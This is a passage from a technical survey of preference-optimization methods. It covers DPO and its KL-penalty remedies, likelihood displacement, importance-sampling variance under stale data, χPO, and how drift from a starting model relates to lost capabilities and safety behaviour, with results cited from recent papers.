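The result depends heavily on the assumption that the reward model's score, r̂, is limited. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail just as DPO does if the reward model could give an uncovered response an unlimited score. They defend the assumption by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. DPO has no separate reward to clip, and its implied reward is a log-ratio with no natural upper limit.

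A bounded reward gives little protection when β is small. In the example, with R′ = 1 and β = 1, the ideal policy can't give C more than 0.7%. With β = 0.1, the bound is 20 nats, but moving all the probability to C requires only 6.9 nats. A reward model that overrated C by 0.87 relative to A would then lead RLHF to the far learner as well. C would keep appearing in online samples, which would make the mistake visible, but the reward model would go on overrating it until someone intervened.

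### Online-KL DPO

Song and colleagues' remedy adds the missing penalty to DPO:

L = L_DPO + λ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

This is the earlier of the two methods named HyPO, and "online-KL DPO" is a clearer name for it. Each step computes the DPO loss on logged pairs, then samples new responses from the learner, two per prompt in the experiments. It uses each new response's log-ratio of learner to reference as a penalty. The new responses don't have to be judged, so the method needs no reward model or extra labels. In the example, nine in ten samples from the far learner would be C, each with a log-ratio of 6.8, and the penalty would lower C's probability.

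In 2024, Song and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts with two Pythia models, using three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Online-KL DPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Online-KL DPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so 44.9 nats is at least 0.85 nats per token. The penalty reduced the KL by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one, and the summaries improved, which suggests that much of the movement away from the reference that it prevented was useless or harmful. The smaller model's win rates varied by about 2.5 points between seeds, so its gain of 4.3 points is less certain than the larger model's 6.1. Even with the penalty, both models ended far from the reference.

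DPO with an online KL penalty still had lower win rates than those published for PPO on the same task, so the missing penalty doesn't explain all of DPO's disadvantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better.

They also trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on chat data. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with online-KL DPO. The online-KL run also penalized long responses, so the gain can't be attributed to the KL penalty alone. It took 18 hours, compared with 3 hours for DPO on the same eight GPUs.

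### Where the probability goes

If DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, other responses must gain probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

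The experiment produced the effect using one-token answers and a single prompt per run. Each prompt gave a statement and asked the model whether it agreed. The experiment first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts. The table shows the preferred token's average probability at the start of training and at its lowest point.

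| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Preferred token's probability | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | yes (other spellings) |

When the preferred and rejected answers had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability. When the two answers were opposites, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred answer, which is harmless.

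Razin and colleagues trace this to the last layer of the network, where a token's score is the inner product of the model's internal state with a vector for that token. DPO moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, which raises the score of any other token whose vector points that way. Suppose, for illustration, that each vector is a single number measuring negativity, with −1 for Yes, 1 for No and 1.5 for Never. If No is preferred to Never, the difference is −0.5, so training makes the state less negative. The scores of No and Never both fall, Never's by more, and the score of Yes rises.

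The same thing can happen to refusals. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and sampled two responses to each from Gemma 2B IT, and separately from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They ranked refusals above compliance and used a reward model to break ties. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs was meant to increase refusals, but on the training prompts Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

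The experiment followed DPO's derivation closely by drawing each model's data from that model, so the behaviour policy and the starting model were the same. Even so, the data for most prompts included no compliant responses, the ones the loss needed to push down.

Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states to identify the pairs that cause displacement. On general preference data, pairs with higher scores led to larger drops in the preferred responses' probability, while the edit distance between the texts was a poor predictor of these drops. When they kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Adding a likelihood term also prevented the drop, but it raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

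These are small models from 2024, and Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often benign in general chat training, where DPO usually improves the answers. But displacement also occurs with larger datasets and on held-out pairs. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and found that the average probability of preferred responses also fell on held-out pairs. They attribute this to how similar the preferred and rejected responses are in many of the dataset's pairs, including one where both are "Female."

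*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how answers can improve while the preferred responses become less probable. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response had typically lost about 10. A loss of 10 on a single token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less probable but barely affects how the model would write the rest of it. The fall in a logged response's probability can therefore make the change in the model's writing look larger than it is.

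According to a theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), probability can flow to other undesirable responses, especially those that were already likely. In the model with separate scores, this happens because rescaling raises the probability of every uncovered response by the same factor, so the most likely one gains the most. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) likewise describes probability concentrating on outputs to which the model already assigns high probability.

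### Remedies that use only the logged responses

Some remedies change the loss so that it distinguishes a learner near the reference policy from one far from it, without generating any responses. Yang and colleagues multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor slightly below 1, so the loss now changes when both responses' log-ratios fall by the same amount. This also reduces the margin between the preferred and rejected responses.

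Im and colleagues penalize changes in the pair's total probability. In its simplest form, the penalty is

λ · ( log[ (π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x)) / (π_ref(y_w|x) + π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )².

The penalty is zero for the near learner and 5.3λ for the far learner. In practice, it uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities in place of each probability. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, length-normalized DPO with the penalty had a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of 25.0%, compared with 21.7% for DPO. An ablation showed that length normalization did not account for the whole gain. SimPO normally uses no reference policy. Adding the penalty introduces one, and it lowered SimPO's score from 26.7% to 25.5%.

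Yang and colleagues' factor and Im and colleagues' penalty both work with a cached reference, provided it stores the two log-probabilities separately, but they are weaker than a KL penalty on fresh samples. In the toy example, A and B have nearly all the probability, so keeping their total fixed also keeps C rare. Two real responses of a few hundred tokens have almost no probability, and the uncovered responses together have almost 100% before and after training. Keeping the pair's total fixed therefore doesn't determine which uncovered responses become more common.

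### Real models give every response some probability

Song and colleagues' proof of infinite KL requires a response with zero probability under the reference. A language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so no such response exists. This rules out an infinite reverse KL, but the policy can still drift far from the reference. In the toy example, the reverse KL can't exceed log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. For a 100-token response with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, the corresponding limit is about 1,150 nats.

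A response can also be missing from the data even when it has positive probability under the reference. If the pairs in the toy example were sampled from the reference, only about one in 500 would include C, and many preference datasets have only one pair per prompt.

Even a very small average error in the implied reward can ruin the learned policy. Song and colleagues give an example similar to this one in an appendix. Suppose all responses are equally good, but the learner's implied reward is 10 too high for one response that the reference gives one time in 10,000. The mean squared error over the reference's responses is only 0.01. But with β = 0.1, that response's probability relative to the other responses grows by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, so the learner gives it almost every time.

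*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for a reference policy that gives every response a positive probability. The proof assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can adjust each response's probability separately. A model then minimizes the DPO loss if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response some probability, however little. The remaining probability can go to responses outside the data. Changing β affects how fast training approaches such a solution, but the solution remains optimal.

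The theorem from Fisch and colleagues shows what the loss permits, but if each response had its own score, gradient descent would favour the preferred responses. They also analyse a simple model that scores each word and ignores word order, so its responses share parameters. When the two responses differ in more than one word, training this model lowers an upper limit on the preferred response's probability. Probability moves towards strings that repeat the word most over-represented in the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

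### Learning that carries over to unseen responses

DPO works in practice because networks generalize, and generalization can also raise the probability of good responses missing from the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the loss contains no direct signal to make such responses more probable, so any increase has to come through shared parameters.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose two features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If the reward is the first feature plus ten times the second, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the two weights in the opposite order, which would make the third response the worst.) The data compare only the first two responses, but if the model's scores depend linearly on the features, that comparison is enough to predict the third response's reward. Starting from equal probabilities, with β = 1,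 the ideal policy gives the third response a probability of 98.9%, so both covered responses should become less probable.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of coverage that takes this into account. It compares how much the features vary under two policies, instead of comparing the probabilities of individual responses. In the example, data split evenly between the first two responses never include the third, so the probability ratio is infinite. But all three responses lie on a line in feature space, and no policy's feature variance is more than four times the data's. The data therefore cover the third response well, with a coverage constant of 4.

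With feature-level coverage, DPO doesn't need data that includes nearly every possible response, which would be impractical to collect, but this helps only if the features the model uses also determine what people prefer. The same kind of generalization occurred in the runs where Yes became more likely after training on No and Never. The model learned a direction from two similar answers, and moving in that direction made an answer nobody wanted more likely.

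Collecting new comparisons can correct such mistakes. Kim and colleagues analyse a version of DPO that samples a new batch of responses from the learner in each round, has judges compare them, and trains again. The original reference stays in the loss, and only the behaviour policy changes. If each batch is large enough, it moves the learner closer to the ideal policy, so the next batch covers that policy better and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. The total number of comparisons needed to reach an error of δ grows in proportion to C · log(1/δ), where C is the feature-level constant. Any method that uses only comparisons of the starting model's responses needs a number that grows at least as fast as C/δ² in the worst case. At δ = 0.01, log(1/δ) is about 5 and 1/δ² is 10,000.

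The proof assumes that the model's features can represent the ideal policy exactly and that the judges' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Unlike online-KL DPO, the method needs new judgements in every round, but it can learn from them whether an uncovered response is good. A KL penalty only discourages the learner from producing that response more often than the reference did.

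## The variance of correcting for old data

Collecting new responses or judgements during training is expensive. Importance sampling is meant to avoid this expense by weighting old responses so that, on average, they stand in for new ones. But the weights can vary so much that a large dataset gives estimates only as precise as a handful of new samples would.

### Reweighting old responses

Let μ be the behaviour policy, π the learner, and f(y) any quantity whose average over the learner's responses we want, such as a reward or a gradient. For a fixed prompt,

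E_π[f(y)] = Σ_y π(y) · f(y) = Σ_y μ(y) · (π(y)/μ(y)) · f(y) = E_μ[ w(y) · f(y) ], where w(y) = π(y)/μ(y).

The near learner from the earlier example gives A, B and C probabilities of 89.91%, 9.99% and 0.1%. If the data was generated by the reference, with probabilities of 60%, 39.9% and 0.1%, the weights are 1.50, 0.25 and 1. Among 1,000 old responses, about 600 are A. Weighted at 1.5 each, they count as roughly 900, the number the learner would have generated.

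The identity divides by μ(y), so it holds only if the behaviour policy can produce every response the learner can. If μ never produces C, C contributes nothing to the estimate, however many responses we collect. For the far learner, which produces C 90% of the time, the average weight would be 0.1 instead of 1, and the estimate would cover only the other 10% of its responses.

Even when the reference can generate C, a small sample may not contain it. If the sample contains one C, the far learner's weight on it is 900, compared with 0.15 for each A and 0.025 for each B.

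### Why long responses have extreme weights

The weight of a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Suppose the T log-ratios are independent and each has variance v. For large T, log w is then roughly normal with variance s² = T·v. The weights must average 1, which forces the mean of log w under μ to be −s²/2. The standard formula for a log-normal variable then gives

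E_μ[w²] = exp( 2·(−s²/2) + 2s² ) = exp(s²).

The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². It equals n when all n weights are the same and falls to 1 when a single weight dominates. For a large sample it approaches

n · (E_μ[w])² / E_μ[w²] = n · exp(−s²).

According to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a gradient computed from weighted samples is about as noisy as one computed from a smaller number of fresh samples.

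If a response has 500 tokens and each token's log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1, then s² = 500 × 0.01 = 5. The effective sample size is exp(−5), or about 0.7%, of the actual number of responses, so a thousand old responses are worth about seven new ones. Half of the total weight falls on 1.3% of the old responses. The effective sample size would be 37% of the actual number at 100 tokens and 0.005% at 1,000 tokens.

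Real tokens are not independent, and a small shift in the same direction on every token adds up faster than random variation. Xie, Boluki and colleagues (2026), in *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization*, measured this sum, log w, while training Qwen3-4B on mathematics. After 31 updates on one batch, its mean absolute value was 8.6 in one run and 11.7 in another, even though the average change per token was about 1% or less. A log-weight of 8.6 multiplies or divides a response's influence by about 5,400.

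### The exp(KL) rule

The KL divergence of the learner from the behaviour policy, L = KL(π ‖ μ), is the average of log w over the learner's responses. If log w stays close to that average, a typical response from the learner is about exp(L) times less likely under μ than under π. A sample of far fewer than exp(L) responses from μ will probably contain no such response.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, turn this into a theorem. With n = exp(L + t) samples, for any t ≥ 0,

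E|estimate − truth| ≤ ‖f‖ · ( e^(−t/4) + 2·√P(log w > L + t/2) ).

Here ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f, and both it and the probability P refer to the learner's responses. With only n = exp(L − t) samples, even the simplest estimate fails. The weights should average 1, but for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(average weight ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − δ).

Let σ be a modest multiple of the typical fluctuation of log w around L. Then roughly exp(L + σ) samples are enough, and exp(L − σ) are too few. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (November 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition that determines whether a sample size between these bounds is enough.

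The variance formula gives a much larger sample size than the exp(KL) rule. Suppose each sample is 100 flips of a fair coin, and we reweight the results to represent a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The KL is 36.8 nats, so the rule gives about 10¹⁶ samples, while the variance formula gives about 3 × 10²¹. Extreme weights dominate the variance, including weights on outcomes that the biased coin would rarely produce. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that the variance can be infinite even when about exp(KL) samples give a moderate average error. In the log-normal example, the KL is s²/2, or 2.5, so the rule gives 12 samples and the variance formula gives 148. The log weights fluctuate by 2.2 nats, however, so 12 is only a rough guide.

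Neither rule helps when a learner has moved as far as Song and colleagues' smaller DPO model, which ended 44.9 nats from its reference. If the reference had generated the data, estimating any average over the learner's responses would take about e^44.9, or 3 × 10¹⁹, old responses. The preference data for Olmo Hybrid contain about 520,000 responses, which is enough for a distance of about 13 nats. Fluctuations could change the 3 × 10¹⁹ estimate by several orders of magnitude, but it would still be too many responses to collect.

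A sample that is too small can also appear adequate. If a learner gives a strange response one time in ten and the reference gives it one time in a million, as in the earlier example, a thousand reference responses will almost certainly all have a weight of 0.9. The effective sample size computed from those weights is 1,000, but the value computed from the true second moment is 0.1. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging convergence by the sample variance for the same reason. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.9 instead of 1, and the common practice of rescaling them to add up to 1 removes that sign.

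### Coverage is the second moment of the weight

In the strange-response example the KL is only 1.06 nats, so exp(KL) is about 3. The rule breaks down because log w is not concentrated: it is −0.1 for nine of the learner's responses in ten and 11.5 for the other. Averaging the weight itself, instead of its logarithm, exposes the problem:

C^π = E_π[π/π_ref] = E_ref[(π/π_ref)²] = 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref).

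*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses C^π as its coverage coefficient. It defines χ² with a factor of ½, so in its notation C^π = 1 + 2χ². When the data come from the reference policy, the effective sample size is n/C^π, so poor coverage and high variance are the same problem.

| Learner | KL, in nats | C^π | Worth of 1,000 reference responses |
|---|---|---|---|
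| Near learner | 0.23 | 1.37 | 728 |
| Far learner | 5.91 | 810 | 1.2 |
| Far learner, if the reference gave C one time in a million | 12.1 | 810,000 | 0.001 |
| Strange response one time in ten | 1.06 | 10,000 | 0.1 |

Making C a thousand times rarer under the reference raises the coefficient a thousandfold but only doubles the KL. If the reference gives C zero probability, both are infinite, so missing support is the limiting case of high variance.

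The coefficient also limits how well a reward model carries over to the learner's responses. If e(y) is its error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π|e| = E_ref[ w·|e| ] ≤ √(C^π) · √(E_ref[e²]).

A reward model with a root mean squared error of 0.01 on the reference's responses could therefore be wrong by 1, on average, on the strange learner's responses. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty for becoming that learner is only 0.1. A KL penalty can be too weak because it grows with the logarithm of the weight, while the possible error grows much faster.

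### χPO

Huang and colleagues therefore add a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. Write z for π/π_ref and consider any penalty of the form β · E_ref[f(z)]. Setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero gives

r(x,y) = β · f′(z) + a constant for each prompt.

For the KL penalty f(z) = z log z, so f′(z) is log z plus a constant, which leads to DPO. For the χ² penalty f(z) = ½(z − 1)² and f′(z) = z − 1. On its own, the χ² penalty can make the best policy give some responses exactly zero probability, and the formula fails there. Adding the two penalties avoids this and gives f′(z) = z + log z. The resulting method, χPO, has the loss

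−log σ( clip[ β·φ(z_w) − β·φ(z_l) ] ), where φ(z) = z + log z.

The clip keeps the difference within twice the assumed range of the rewards. Apart from the clip, χPO is DPO with φ in place of the logarithm. A cache still works if it stores both log-probabilities, but equal errors in them no longer cancel, because φ depends on each ratio separately.

When a response has become much less probable than under the reference, z is near zero and φ is close to the logarithm, so χPO resembles DPO. The two methods differ when a response gains probability. If rewards range from 0 to R, χPO's penalty limits the increase to a factor of about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) for a KL penalty. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

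With β = 0.1, the far learner now implies that C's reward is 91 above A's, compared with 0.87 under DPO, because C's ratio of 900 enters φ directly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, we can rule that policy out without seeing C in the data.

The loss still compares only logged pairs, so the protection comes from the bound on rewards. Huang and colleagues assume that the implied rewards of any two responses differ by at most a constant V, for every policy the model could represent. A neural network isn't guaranteed to satisfy this assumption, and the clip acts only on the logged pairs.

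Huang and colleagues' main example has one prompt and four kinds of response. The reference gives a safe response 50% of the time. A good one and a bad one each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of logged pairs, and filler makes up the rest. The true rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. About 14% of the time, no pair contains the good or the bad response, so the data fit equally well if the two rewards are swapped. Suppose n = 10,000, β = 0.05, and training settles on the swapped rewards:

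| | Safe | Bad | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.005% | 0.25 |
| Best policy under the KL penalty | 31% | 69% | 0.16 |
| Best policy under χPO's penalty | 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.50 |

With the KL penalty, every logged response becomes less probable, which is the displacement that Razin and colleagues observed in real models. Raising β prevents the collapse, but β must exceed 1/(2 log n), where n is the number of pairs. This threshold falls slowly, from 0.054 for 10,000 pairs to 0.036 for a million, so a developer with a lot of data would still have to restrain the learner almost as strongly.

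The general guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π\*. With the best choice of β, the trained policy's average reward is lower by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √( C^π\* · log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent. Only π\* needs good coverage. For DPO, by contrast, the corresponding requirement depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class. The proof assumes that the reference wrote the data, that choices follow Bradley–Terry, and that the model can represent the ideal policy. It also offers little when π\* is far away. C^π is never below exp(KL), so matching a policy 44.9 nats from the reference would still take more than 10¹⁹ comparisons.

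Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training Pythia 1B, a small, older model, to summarize Reddit posts. The table shows win rates against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three seeds.

| β | Passes over the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
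| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the standard setting of one pass and β = 0.05, the methods tie, but χPO tolerates long training and a small β, under which DPO collapses. χPO also ended much closer to the reference in KL. Some of this is automatic, because χPO adds its χ² term to a KL penalty of the same strength and so constrains the policy more than DPO does at the same β. The evidence supports χPO as a safer method when β is badly chosen, but doesn't show that its best results are better than DPO's.

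### Whether a likelihood term is enough

A simpler remedy is to add to DPO a supervised loss on the reference's responses. Huang and colleagues prove that this has no guarantee comparable to χPO's. In their example, the two candidate policies differ only in that the good and bad responses are swapped. The reference gives those responses equal probability, so the supervised loss is the same for both policies, and so is the DPO loss when neither response is in the data. A slightly larger version of the example covers every β. With constant probability, the shortfall is at least 1/16 when β is below 1/(2 log n) and at least of order 1/log n when β is above it, whereas χPO's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n.

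The construction is extreme, since the model can represent only two policies and ties are always resolved in favor of the wrong one. Earlier guarantees for this combined loss assume convexity, meaning that the model can also represent blends of the candidate reward functions. A large network may be able to approximate these blends even though it doesn't satisfy the assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the mathematics results for CPO and ORPO, whose likelihood terms seemed to help, but it does mean that a likelihood term can't be relied on when the data contain no information about a rare response.

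### What DPO avoids by not reweighting

DPO doesn't use the ratio π_θ/π_ref to correct for where the data came from, although the ratio looks like an importance weight. The loss passes it through a logarithm and then a sigmoid, so each pair's weight stays between 0 and 1 however old the responses are. Correcting for the data's source would require weighting each pair by the product of its two responses' importance weights. In the 500-token example, this would raise s² from 5 to 10 and reduce the effective sample size to 0.005% of the pairs.

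In exchange, DPO still averages over the behaviour policy's pairs, so training can keep improving the fit on responses the learner no longer gives. SimPO and the other offline methods do the same. Weights computed from a fixed reference can also become concentrated, as GGPO's did.

### Experiments with stale responses

Most controlled tests of stale data use reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program checks the answers. These tests rarely use the exact weight of a whole response. The clipped token ratios of PPO and GRPO correct the choice of each token, but not the probability of reaching that point in the text or of what follows. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, note that the product of clipped ratios is not the exact weight, and that the exact weight is impractical because its variance grows too quickly with length.

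Clipping can work well at moderate staleness. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that took 32 updates on each batch of answers to grade-school math problems. Training on fresh data gave 52.6% accuracy. The other rows show two seeds each.

| Treatment of stale data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clipped token ratios | 53.8%, 52.1% |
| Tightly clipped ratio for the whole response | 52.3%, 53.1% |
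| No correction | 48.1%, 49.1% |
| Unclipped token ratios | 48.0%, 46.3% |

The unclipped correction did no better than ignoring the staleness, and on one seed it did worse.

Xie and colleagues found much greater harm with the same number of updates. Their alternative to GRPO, ratio-free policy optimization (RFPO), drops the ratio and weights each token's log-probability only by how well the response scored relative to other responses to the same prompt. With one update per batch, the two methods are nearly identical.

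| Updates per batch | GRPO, mathematics | RFPO, mathematics | GRPO, coding | RFPO, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9% | – | 66.7% | – |
| 8 | 86.1% | 87.3% | 38.4% | 67.2% |
| 32 | 82.4% | 87.5% | 23.5% | 66.9% |

The gap between these results and those of the 1-billion-parameter model may come from response length. Xie and colleagues allowed responses of up to 4,096 tokens in mathematics and 8,192 in coding. They also trained for longer, and no experiment separates these two possible causes.

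RFPO still needs an old policy, because it ignores a token once the token's probability has moved by more than 0.1 from its value at the start of the batch in the direction the update favours. Without this rule, accuracy on 100 mathematics problems fell from 91% to 61%. Xie and colleagues also tried GRPO's ratio with RFPO's rule, and RFPO's objective with GRPO's clipping. On mathematics, either combination recovered most of the lost accuracy. On coding, both versions with the ratio collapsed and both without it stayed stable. Dropping the ratio therefore worked as long as something else limited the drift. DPO has no such limit on the responses it doesn't see.

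Xie and colleagues compared GRPO's and RFPO's gradients with gradients from fresh responses to see where the error came from. In one run, after 31 updates, GRPO's mean squared error was 2.5 times RFPO's. The variances were similar, so the excess was nearly all bias. Clipped token ratios had kept the variance down but had not removed the mismatch. In another run, after 4 to 8 updates, there was less drift and GRPO's gradient was slightly more accurate than RFPO's.

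GRPO performed even worse with a more faithful ratio. When it divided by the probabilities from the inference engine that generated the responses, accuracy at 8 updates per batch fell from 86.1% to 71.8% in mathematics and from 38.4% to 4.1% in coding. The engine and the training software differed by an average of only 0.014 in log-probability per token. RFPO lost less than a point on either task, though at 32 updates it fell to 79.4% in mathematics, about the same as GRPO.

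Comparisons like these depend on the correction being active. In *Probe the Harness* (2026), when the sampler received new weights only every 96 updates, training with PPO clipping reached 73–74% on grade-school mathematics and then fell below 30% on all three seeds. The software computed the ratio against the learner's own current probabilities, so the ratio was always 1 and the clip never acted. Capping ratios computed against the sampler's actual probabilities removed the collapse. Xie and colleagues' GRPO runs did not have this fault, since their logs show some ratios reaching a separate cap of 3.

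*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) softens the correction by raising each weight to a power α between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full weights). It chooses the largest α that keeps the effective sample size above a target. In the log-normal case, the effective fraction of the sample is exp(−α²s²), so keeping half the sample at s² = 5 requires α = 0.37. The weighted sample then represents a blend of the old policy and the learner. TETPO beat the methods it was compared with on mathematics when the data was very stale.

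Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, instead test each old token at random, accepting it with a probability proportional to its ratio. Accepted tokens follow the learner's distribution, so they get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep their ratios. They report consistent gains and conclude that the change adds no bias, but a simple example contradicts this. Suppose the old policy chooses each of two tokens 50% of the time, while the learner chooses the first 80% of the time. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, and the test always accepts the first token. With a weight of 1, that token counts for 50% of the sample instead of 80%, so the method lowers the variance partly by correcting less.

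At extreme staleness, a clip loose enough to learn from old responses can also make training unstable. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a staleness of 1,024. Relaxing the clip to allow ratios up to 5 restored strong early learning, so the old responses still contained useful information, but training later collapsed. The collapse came from updates that lowered the probability of tokens in poorly scored responses after the learner had moved away from the policy that wrote them. Masking a broad enough set of those tokens kept training stable. DPO also lowers the probability of rejected responses that the learner may have stopped giving, but its weight on a pair shrinks as the margin grows, whereas GRPO's weights do not shrink in this way.

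## What drift from the starting model costs

Preference training is supposed to change a model's responses, so drift is not a loss in itself. How much the model loses depends on which responses change, and both the data and the anchor affect how far it drifts. This qualifies the usual argument for a strong reference, which is that a weak anchor lets the model drift and that drift destroys behaviour learned in pretraining and earlier fine-tuning. Most of the recent evidence comes from RL or supervised fine-tuning, not from preference pairs.

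### Outputs, behaviour and weights

Output drift is a change in the probabilities of responses to some set of prompts, and KL divergence measures it. Capability drift is a change in how often the model succeeds at a task, such as the fall in GSM8K scores after SimPO training. Safety drift is a change in how often the model refuses harmful requests, invents facts or gives in to a mistaken user. If a model's output probabilities stay the same on every prompt, so do its capabilities and safety behaviour, but a model can keep its test scores while writing very differently.

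Change in the weights is a poor guide to all of these. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs, while a small weight change in a sensitive direction can change many outputs.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared several measures of change in a small image classifier. They trained it to recognize clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained it further on the digits alone, with either supervised labels or RL, and its accuracy on clothing fell. The table shows how much of the variation in that drop each measure explained (R², from a quadratic fit).

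| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the digit task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the digit task | 0.93 |
| Internal activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |

Numerical precision can also distort how many weights appear to change. RL seemed to leave many weights untouched because 16-bit numbers rounded away its small updates. With 32-bit numbers, the updates were no longer sparse, and performance was identical.

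Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, ran a similar test in which RL on the digits cut clothing accuracy from 88.7% to 16.7%. They tried twelve optimizer changes or limits on weight movement, the best of which kept accuracy at only about 50%, while a penalty on changes in the network's outputs kept it at 86%. Penalizing weight changes can fail badly in larger models too. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard method, penalizes each weight's movement according to how much the weight mattered at the start. In one run with this penalty on a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, the score on a document-reading benchmark fell from 64.4 to 3.8.

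### A large harmless change and a small harmful one

Suppose the starting model solves a type of puzzle 1% of the time and the learner solves it 99% of the time, while the relative probabilities among the correct answers, and among the wrong ones, stay the same. The KL divergence between the two models is then 0.98 · log 99, or 4.5 nats, in both directions, and all of it comes from the learner's improvement.

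*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) used RL, with some replay of earlier successes, to train Qwen2.5-3B on logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. Accuracy on new puzzles rose from 6.5% to 96.6%. That change alone requires a reverse KL of at least 2.5 nats, however the model words its answers. The share of puzzles it solved at least once in 64 attempts also rose, from 76.4% to 100%, so the model lost nothing measurable on this task.

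Suppose the starting model complies with a dangerous request one time in 10,000, and the learner complies one time in 100. The reverse KL is 0.036 nats, less than a hundredth of the KL in the puzzle example. If one prompt in a thousand is like this and nothing else changes, the average KL over all prompts is about 0.00004 nats.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) found something similar in measured behaviour in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, though they didn't report the KL. They trained four models with RL on mathematics or coding, then tested safety, factual accuracy and other kinds of behaviour. The average metric moved by only 1.5 percentage points. But Llama 3.1 8B became much more likely to answer questions it should have declined for lack of knowledge, which sharply raised its hallucination rate.

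KL limits the possible damage only when it is small. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, a learner within 0.1 nats of it, in reverse KL on that prompt, must still refuse at least 92% of the time. At 4.6 nats, the learner could comply every time. At the 45 and 69 nats that Song and colleagues measured after DPO, the KL no longer rules out any particular change in behaviour, so the harm depends on how the learner's behaviour has changed.

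### What sets the distance

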